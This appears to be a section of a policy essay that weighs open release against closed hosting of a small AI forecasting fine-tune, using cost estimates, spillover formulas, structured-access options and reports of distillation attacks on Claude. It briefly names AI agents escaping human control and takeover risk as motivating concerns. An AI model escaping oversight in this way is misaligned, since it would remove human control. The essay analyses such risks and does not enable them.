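Frontier companies need an outsider's training data much less because they already spend heavily on their own, though exactly how much is unclear. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending on environments for coding and computer use at tens of millions of dollars a year. These figures differ by a factor of at least ten, perhaps partly because The Information was reporting on possible future spending on all kinds of environments.

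The suppliers' revenue makes the larger figure more believable. According to *The future of Meta superintelligence*, by the AI and chip research firm SemiAnalysis, three companies that sell training data and environments (Mercor, Surge and Handshake) each had more than $1 billion in annualized revenue. Three newer ones, barely a year old, had about $100 million each. The firm's analysts expected AI laboratories to spend more than $10 billion on data in 2026, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese article about a discussion among them. A single high-quality software task could cost over $10,000.

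OpenForecaster's training questions cost only about $2,200 to make, so a frontier company would save almost nothing by downloading them. It could pay for a similar set out of even the smallest of these budgets, and could use a stronger model to write the questions. A new idea for scoring answers is different, because a company can't pay for an idea that nobody has had yet. But a company with many researchers working on rewards has a good chance of finding the idea itself, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it already has.

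If a task costs $1,000, a set of 5,000 costs $5 million, which is too much for small teams and far beyond most university groups. A published environment or pipeline can therefore give them something they would not otherwise have had.

### What one API customer adds

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). A toolmaker that spends $1 million a year on their APIs supplies 0.001% of that revenue.

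The effect looks even smaller next to the companies' growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annualized revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in late August, an average increase of $1 million about every five minutes. If the toolmaker took its business elsewhere, the companies would reach any given level of revenue about five minutes later.

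Anthropic is also unlikely to have an agent project waiting for another $1 million. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its share sale, that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Computing power seems to limit the company more than cash does, and serving a customer uses some of that computing power.

Total revenue still matters to these companies, and investors would notice if thousands of toolmakers left at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Half of that falls due by the end of 2030, and the company can't pay it from its savings. Anthropic also made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s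 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

Comparing a purchase with a release requires a dollar value for each. 许 reports that laboratories keep more than 85% of API revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, so $1 million of purchases leaves about $850,000. Counting all of this as help to agent development overstates the contribution, since the company also pays for sales, offices and other research, but it avoids guessing the share that goes to agents.

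### What one release adds

The rough formula given earlier multiplied the number of builders by the gain to each and the months gained. It's more useful to break these into parts that someone could try to measure:

release spillover = builders reached × share who adopt × time saved × share not available otherwise

"Builders reached" is the number of agent builders who know about the release and could use it. "Time saved" is the work it saves each of them, compared with starting from nothing. The last term is the share of that saving they could not have got from another paper, package or model. The result is in months of a team's work, and multiplying it by the cost of a month converts it to dollars.

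Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a reasoning fine-tune. The nearest evidence on adoption is a Metaculus survey from late 2024, in which one of thirteen makers of successful forecasting bots had done any fine-tuning. They were building forecasters, so they should have been unusually interested in fine-tuning. Metaculus didn't ask whether they had used someone else's published model.

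The inputs in the next table are therefore all assumptions, and the results are calculated from them. The low case is meant to resemble a small forecasting model whose recipe is close to others already available. The high case is closer to a complete recipe for training a research agent.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Builders reached (assumed) | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share who adopt (assumed) | 2% | 10% |
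| Months saved per adopter (assumed) | 1 | 4 |
| Share not available otherwise (assumed) | 2% | 60% |
| Months of work saved in total | 0.08 | 240 |
| Cost of a month of a team's work (assumed) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Release spillover | $1,600 | $4,800,000 |

In the low case, four builders adopt the release and together save about two and a half days that they couldn't have saved another way. The $850,000 from the API purchases is more than 500 times the value of this spillover, so publishing hardly reduces the benefit of leaving the API. In the high case, the release spillover is more than five times as large as the API spillover, and the argument against publishing succeeds.

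To see what makes the difference, take the high case and change one assumption at a time to its low value:

| Assumption changed | Release spillover | Larger than $850,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,800,000 | Yes |
| Builders reached | $960,000 | Yes |
| Share who adopt | $960,000 | Yes |
| Months saved | $1,200,000 | Yes |
| Share not available otherwise | $160,000 | No |

Of the four assumptions, only the share of the gains not available otherwise changes the answer by itself. This also holds for a small toolmaker that would have spent $30,000 a year on APIs, 85% of which is $25,500. In the low case, the release spillover is $1,600, far below $25,500. Raising any one of the other three assumptions to its high value increases the spillover to $8,000 at most, but raising this share to 60% increases it to $48,000.

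This result depends partly on the range given to each assumption. The share not available otherwise varies by a factor of 30 between the two cases, while each of the other assumptions varies by a factor of four or five. The wider range is reasonable because the parts of actual releases differ so much in how easily they could be replaced. The formula S′ was already public before OpenForecaster's release, so nobody needed the release to get it. At the other extreme, a small team couldn't afford to replace the experiment records that Wang, Liu and colleagues collected.

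The number of adopters is also very uncertain. If the number of builders reached and the share who adopt were both at their low values, the high case would fall to $192,000, and publication would no longer cancel the benefit. Reuse can also spread further than the formula allows, as when DeepRubric published its own version of DR Tulu's recipe.

The comparison also depends on the period covered, because the toolmaker avoids the API bill every year, while the release helps less as better models and recipes appear. Over three years, $1 million a year in purchases would be worth $2.55 million at the same 85%. That is still less than the release spillover in the high case, but by a much smaller margin than over one year.

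### One toolmaker or all of them

These calculations estimate what happens if a single toolmaker changes its behavior. Both effects can then look negligible, because losing one customer will hardly affect the frontier companies, and another team may soon publish a similar recipe.

Both spillovers are larger for many toolmakers together than for one. If every forecasting team had kept its work private, none could have built on the others' papers, and similar recipes would probably not have appeared so close together. Agent builders would therefore have missed a much larger share of the gains without the whole set of releases than without any one of them. Similarly, a thousand customers who each spend $1 million a year add up to $1 billion, or 1% of the two companies' combined revenue in July 2026.

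A fair comparison has to treat publishing and the API boycott the same way, either individually or as part of a wider trend. Counting the boycott as part of a movement while assuming others would have published the release anyway would favor publishing, whereas weighing all the published recipes together against a single toolmaker's API bill would favor the opposite conclusion.

### Who gets the help

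Even if the two spillovers are worth the same in dollars, one may matter more than the other, because API revenue goes to the companies that build the most capable agents, while published weights mostly help small teams that are further behind.

For someone who mainly fears the first agents capable enough to escape human control, money for the frontier companies is probably worse than help for small builders. Helping a small team catch up doesn't bring those agents closer unless it also makes the leaders hurry. If a toolmaker considers a dollar for a frontier company ten times as harmful as a dollar's worth of help to small builders, the $850,000 counts as $8.5 million, more than the release spillover even in the high case.

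Someone more worried about large numbers of people running agents without supervision might reverse these weights. Multiplying by ten raises the low case to $16,000, still far below $850,000, and the high case to $48 million. Disagreement about who should get the help can therefore change the verdict on a release that many builders would use and couldn't replace, but it doesn't change the verdict in the low case.

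A new training method could also help the frontier companies, because their researchers can read the paper. At their scale, even a tiny improvement would be worth a lot. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Saving 0.002% of that would be worth about $800,000 a year, almost as much as the toolmaker's $1 million in API purchases. Only part of the spending goes on training, so the method would have to improve training by more than 0.002% to save that much, and it would save nothing if Anthropic already had an equivalent. Still, a toolmaker who left the API to avoid helping frontier companies should worry more about publishing an original training method than about publishing the weights of a small forecaster.

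## Keeping the fine-tuned weights closed: what it prevents and what it costs

A toolmaker can let the public use a fine-tune without giving anyone a copy, or publish a full account of the training without releasing a model. Premise 5 of the argument against publishing holds only if some arrangement like these avoids most of the help that publishing would give agent builders, without driving away the tool's intended users.

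### Ways to share a model without publishing its weights

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement in which people can use a model but can't learn enough about it to build a modified version. This arrangement needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who can use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building their own copy. A toolmaker worried about agents mainly needs the second set. But an agent can send questions to a forecasting service as easily as a person can, so the toolmaker may also want to limit automated use.

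With a hosted service, the toolmaker runs the model and users send it questions. FutureSearch sells forecasts this way. When Astral Codex Ten tried the service in mid-2026, one forecast took five minutes and used $8 of credit. The toolmaker can instead give the weights to a few vetted partners, such as a university group or a ministry. A gated download is open to anyone who registers and accepts a license, which might forbid training agents. With delayed release, the toolmaker publishes the weights after a fixed period or once similar models are available. The toolmaker can also publish test scores but not the data pipeline, reward or settings.

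Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries had access by mid-2026, including Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. A small toolmaker could also start with a few users and add more later.

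| Option | Blocks further training? | Blocks merging? | Blocks distillation? | Blocks copying the recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not if a paper explains it |
| Weights for vetted partners | Unless a partner leaks them | Unless a partner leaks them | Unless a partner leaks them | Not if a paper explains it |
| Gated download | Only for people who obey the license | Only for people who obey the license | Only for people who obey the license | Not if a paper explains it |
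| Delayed release | Until the release | Until the release | Until the release | Only if the paper is delayed too |
| Results without the recipe | No | No | No | Mostly |

Publishing results without the recipe doesn't change what people can do with the weights, so a toolmaker can combine it with any of the other options.

Vetting becomes less reliable as the number of partners grows. Shevlane points out that people can easily pass on information. If each of 20 partners independently has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

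A license for a gated download is even harder to enforce, because the toolmaker can't see what people do on their own computers. Shevlane lists some technical protections. One adds extra weights that have no effect unless someone changes them. For example, two connections could carry the same signal with weights of +1,000 and −1,000, which cancel out. If further training changes one weight by 0.1%, the pair adds an error as large as the signal. Another method encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. These methods date from 2018 to 2021. Shevlane considers hosting much more secure, since a determined attacker may still recover a model from a local copy.

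Delaying release works best for a fine-tune that will soon have rivals. If an equally good open model is six months away, publishing now gives agent builders a six-month advantage, and waiting five months cuts that to one. A hosted service can reach most users in the meantime. The toolmaker could also promise to release the weights as soon as someone else's open model matches the fine-tune's score on new questions. Agent builders would then gain little from the release, but auditors could still learn a lot from it.

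### What a reader can copy from a detailed paper

The forecasting company Mantic has kept its fine-tuned weights closed but described its training in detail. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, Mantic explains how it trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. It reports using the Brier score as the reward, which made training more stable than the log score did. It also reports generating 8 answers per question and using a batch size of 64, because larger batches tended to make training unstable. The post also explains how to correct for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights.

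However, Mantic also withheld the details of its research agents, which collect and summarize evidence before each forecast, and of the special tools the model uses to turn its reasoning into a probability. The post describes both only in outline. With them, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without them, training added only about 3 points, and the model's score stayed below 38.6. A rival forecaster who copied only the training method would therefore probably score below Mantic's starting point of 38.6.

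An agent builder with no interest in forecasting loses less when the weights stay closed, because the training advice applies to other tasks. The *Tinker Forecasting Note*, in the documentation of a separate training project called retrain, lists what "transfers cleanly" from Mantic's post, including keeping the two pieces of software consistent, using rewards that can't become extremely large, and comparing only a few answers per question when ties are rare. The note isn't evidence that anyone has trained a better agent this way, but its author separated the general advice from the forecasting advice without downloadable weights.

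An earlier paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough idea of how much of a result readers can reproduce. It describes the algorithms and settings but links only to a test dataset. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions improved its Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199 (lower is better). Adding 100,000 questions from Lightning Rod Labs' proprietary generator and combining seven forecasts for each question brought it to 0.190. Someone who collected public Polymarket questions and followed the paper could hope for at least 0.016 of the 0.025 improvement, or 64%. Each training run took eight H100 chips about three days, which would cost $1,440 at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

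The paper also describes failures that would be expensive for readers to discover themselves. After training with ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. When training omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share was only 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched to Chinese mid-answer. Mantic cites this paper as a promising precedent, and *AlphaBet* cites both projects.

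Fine-tuned weights published without the training method mostly help small builders who use the same base model, while frontier companies have more use for a good method. So a toolmaker who keeps the weights closed but publishes a detailed paper withholds what small builders need and gives frontier companies the only part they are likely to want. If the toolmaker stopped using the API to avoid helping those companies, publishing the weights and withholding the method would serve that aim better, at least when the method is new.

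### Partial releases

Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Shevlane explains that this was a poor compromise because the model was useless to anyone who couldn't replace the code but fully functional for anyone who found a substitute online. OpenAI initially published only smaller versions of its GPT-2 language model, which it expected to write less convincing fake news, but they were also generally worse at everything else.

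Shevlane concludes that withholding information about a technology can't prevent its bad uses while allowing the good ones, because people know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like. This is convincing for a general training method but less so for a narrow fine-tune. An election forecaster's weights let a newspaper make forecasts but do little for a coding agent, while the reward used to train the forecaster might help both.

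Withholding part of a release offers protection only if agent builders want that part and can't easily replace it. Keeping OpenForecaster's basic scoring formula secret would have achieved nothing, since other researchers had already published it. Withholding the code for a tested question pipeline, as Turtel and colleagues did with *Future-as-Label*, could achieve more, although agent builders can pay to use that pipeline. Expensive records of machine-learning experiments are the best candidate for withholding, because small teams can't afford to recreate them.

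### How closed models leak

Competitors can also distill closed models, because they need only the models' answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account's use might not have stopped them. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) named six companies that had trained on answers from American models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* attributes 151 million queries to Alibaba alone.

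Some of this copying doesn't involve the developer's service. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that companies also buy recorded conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop. It's less clear how much the copiers gain. The disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters to China's AI industry as a whole (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

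Copying a narrow fine-tune takes relatively few answers. DR Tulu, the research agent, got most of its improvement from imitating 16,000 sessions generated by GPT-5. A nonprofit that keeps its prices low for the public therefore also makes its model cheaper to copy. At $8 each, 16,000 forecasts would cost $128,000, which few people would pay to copy a small forecaster. At 10 cents each, they would cost $1,600, less than OpenForecaster's final training run.

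To make distillation harder, a host can show users only the probability and hide the reasoning. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, provide some evidence that this would make the forecasts harder to correct. AI forecasters often give inconsistent probabilities, such as a higher chance that a candidate will win by at least five points than by at least one. The team fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model to correct a group of related forecasts together, using the reasoning for each. This improved the Brier score of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

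The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would be a bad idea for a forecasting service, because an honest customer who looked suspicious would get deliberately worse probabilities without knowing it.

Weights can also be stolen. A nonprofit probably can't protect its servers as well as a frontier company can, though its weights are a less tempting target. People also spread know-how, such as the lesson that large batches made training unstable, when they change jobs or work on several projects, without having to copy any files. One of OpenForecaster's developers, for example, also worked on rubric rewards at Meta.

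Hosting therefore slows copying but does not prevent it, and the delay may be enough for a fine-tune that will be out of date in six months.

### Checking forecasts without the weights

Nobody outside Mantic can repeat the test in which its model scored 45.8, because they don't have the model. But outsiders can judge a closed forecaster by recording its forecasts before the events happen. Mantic's system, for instance, competes in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for people and AI systems. According to Astral Codex Ten, it placed in the top ten in spring 2026 and was in the top ten again partway through the summer.

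One tournament isn't enough evidence, though. The forecasting company Preseen came third in the same spring tournament and had fallen to fortieth by the middle of the next one. On the 1,265 questions used by Turtel and colleagues, a Brier score difference of 0.011 between a fine-tuned model and OpenAI's o1 was just large enough to be statistically significant, while a difference of 0.010 was not. Each tournament has only about 50 questions, so the difference would have to be about five times as large to be significant.

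A track record is also weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for the distant future will be. Astral Codex Ten asked the AI forecasters FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the rate of colds in the US was to halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the AI forecasters might share a mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040. They also gave a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI only a 1% to 2% chance. The blog's author, who hopes for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside their expertise. That may be right, but the forecasters' record on elections and wars isn't enough to tell.

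When a forecast is hard to score, researchers with the weights could investigate it by asking the same question in a thousand different ways, removing pieces of evidence and examining the model's internal activity. They could do some of this through a hosted service, but a thousand forecasts at $8 each would cost $8,000, and the host might replace the model halfway through. Closed weights therefore hinder evaluation more for long-range forecasters and research assistants than for short-range forecasters, whose answers are easier to score.

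### Trust lock-in

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought describes trust lock-in as one of the two biggest risks from rapid progress in AI tools for judgement. People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others use. If an early popular tool doesn't deserve that trust, better tools may be unable to replace it, especially if it recommends itself and criticizes its rivals. Forethought thinks such a tool is more likely to be a mediocre one that became popular first than one designed to manipulate people.

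The risk is greatest for tools that judge what is true, such as misinformation trackers, and smaller for forecasting, where a competitor can win users with a better record. Forethought recommends open tools that outsiders can audit, so that people who disagree about which tool to trust can examine how each one works. It also suggests that organizations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools instead of building their own.

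Auditors don't always need the weights to be public. Shevlane suggests letting researchers send an analysis program to the developer, who runs it on the private weights and returns the results. The difficulty is deciding which researchers get this access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports it for academics but raises the question of how to include a wide enough range of institutions. Someone other than the developer should choose the auditors, because a developer could leave out its harshest critics.

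An auditor can ask a downloaded forecaster about hundreds of elections and find that it overestimates one party's chances, but finding out why may still require the training questions. Publication also lets anyone retrain the model to favor one party and distribute the new version under a similar name, whereas users of a hosted service at least know whose version they are getting.

### Private forecasting profits

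Two founders told Astral Codex Ten that their private forecasting systems had made large profits. Preseen turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, and FutureSearch was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market as a whole rose or fell. These companies may not be typical, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them. Preseen's founder didn't expect to repeat those gains, since the system had already taken most of the easy profits and rivals with similar AI were competing for the rest.

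Modest forecasting skill can also be profitable, at least in a simulation. Turtel and colleagues calculated that if their model had bet on one share in each of its 1,265 test questions, it would have made $52 on bets costing $433, even though its forecasts were less accurate overall than the market's prices. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market's prices implied an uncertain outcome. The team warns that this is not an estimate of what the model could earn in financial markets, which are thousands of times larger.

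Traders profit by knowing things other traders don't, so a trading company has a reason to keep its model private even if the model would do little to help agents. Forethought worries that whoever has the best tools will turn better information into money or political influence, then use them to stay ahead.

Publishing a small forecaster would only partly prevent this, because everyone would get a free tool but not the best one. Wealthy firms can also make better use of published work. Two of the four members of Yuan's team work at AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater. The team started from an open-weight model, and its paper cites both *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* and Mantic's post. A hedge fund can combine such methods with private data and capital that most readers don't have.

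### Hosting costs and confidential questions

Renting one H100 chip for a year at $2.50 an hour costs $21,900, nearly nine times as much as OpenForecaster's final training run. A small model could run on a cheaper chip, and the toolmaker could turn it off when nobody was using it, but someone would still have to maintain the service. If the toolmaker rents chips from a company that also builds agents, some of the money helps that company.

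Shevlane acknowledges that hosting may be too expensive for academic groups and proposes a shared platform that would host many developers' models. Experts on its staff would decide who could use which abilities. Sharing the platform would lower the cost for each developer, but an attacker who broke into it could steal many models at once.

Privacy may be a bigger problem than cost. A company that asks how likely a merger is to be blocked reveals to the host that it is considering one, and a ministry that asks about a coup reveals which government it is worried about. A host that also trades could profit from such questions. Even an honest host has to look at some traffic to detect distillation or enforce a ban on agents. Shevlane mentions ways of monitoring that protect privacy but treats the problem as unsolved. People who run the weights on their own computers don't have to trust a host.

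### Wide access and the case for secrecy

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden argues that good AI forecasting should quickly become widely available. If the tools become powerful enough, AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need to get them at about the same time so that they can check one another. Suppose a government rejects a treaty because its private AI forecaster predicts the treaty will fail. Without a comparable forecaster, the opposition can't tell whether the prediction is genuine or an excuse.

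Finnveden thinks that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from mistakes that powerful people would avoid if they were better informed. If people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, Finnveden's estimate of it would fall by more than half. Finnveden also recommends that institutions with different politics check the methods behind important AI tools, or train their own truth-seeking models and see whether these reach similar conclusions.

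A hosted service can provide much of what Finnveden wants, since an opposition party can ask it questions without having the weights. But a government could order the host to cut the party off, which it couldn't easily do if the party had its own copy. Institutions that want to train their own models also need a training recipe, so the proposal for independent training is the part of Finnveden's case that most clearly supports full publication.

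One argument for secrecy is that publication is permanent, while a toolmaker can always release closed weights later. Publication also may not spread power as widely as its supporters hope. Shevlane compares AI tools to handcuffs, which mostly help the police even if everyone owns a pair, because only the police have the authority to make arrests. In the same way, a frontier company with enormous computing power can do more with a published training method than an opposition party can. Publishing a technology lets people use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. If most people want forecasts rather than weights, the toolmaker can provide forecasts through a website and keep the method from agent builders.

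The case for keeping the weights closed is strongest for an original method that would improve agents at many tasks. It is much weaker for an ordinary forecasting fine-tune, because agent builders can get similar methods elsewhere and secrecy would mostly inconvenience auditors and users. Also, if the nonprofit that hosts the tool goes bankrupt, users lose it unless someone else has the weights.

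### A nonprofit with an eight-billion-parameter forecaster

Suppose, using invented figures, that a nonprofit has trained an eight-billion-parameter forecaster. Fifty organizations want to use it instead of a frontier API that would cost each of them $4,000 a year. Thirty-five are happy to use the nonprofit's website, which it will run in any case. The other 15 have confidential questions that they won't send to a small nonprofit. If they can't have their own copy of the model, they will go back to a frontier company, which offers stronger security and a detailed contract.

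| | Full release | Weights with evaluations only | Hosted service with outside auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations served | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| API purchases that resume each year | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| What agent builders get | Weights and recipe | Weights | Answers to their questions |
| What outsiders can check | The training and the model | The model | What the auditors test, and the public record |
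| What the nonprofit can still change | Nothing already published | It can add the recipe later | It can publish the weights, the recipe or both later |

"Evaluations only" means the nonprofit publishes test questions, forecasts and scores but not its data pipeline or reward. It should also name the base model and give the cutoff date for its training questions, so outsiders can test the forecaster on later events. If it chooses the hosted service instead, the auditors should send some questions through ordinary accounts without warning. Otherwise, the nonprofit could give the auditors a better model than its customers use.

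If the recipe is similar to those already available, full release is the best choice, because offering the model only as a hosted service would help agents more. Under the earlier low estimate, full release would be worth about $1,600 to agent builders. Hosting alone would prevent most of that help, but it would return $60,000 a year in purchases to frontier companies, or about $51,000 after the direct costs of serving those customers.

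Suppose the nonprofit has invented a way to score forecasts about events that are years away, and the same method could train agents on tasks whose results take a long time to arrive. Publishing only the weights and evaluations would still serve all 50 organizations while keeping the method private. Auditors could read the method under a confidentiality agreement, and the nonprofit could publish it once another team had released something similar.

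Hosting the model without releasing its weights is better only if access to the weights would give agent builders help worth more than about $51,000 a year. That's unlikely for a small model that forecasts world events but possible for one that predicts the results of machine-learning experiments. Even then, the nonprofit could give private copies to the 15 organizations with confidential questions. If each had a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%.

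If the nonprofit isn't sure how useful its work would be to agents, it can start with the website and ask a few outside researchers to test the weights on agent tasks. About $13,000 would go to frontier companies during the three months it waits for the results.
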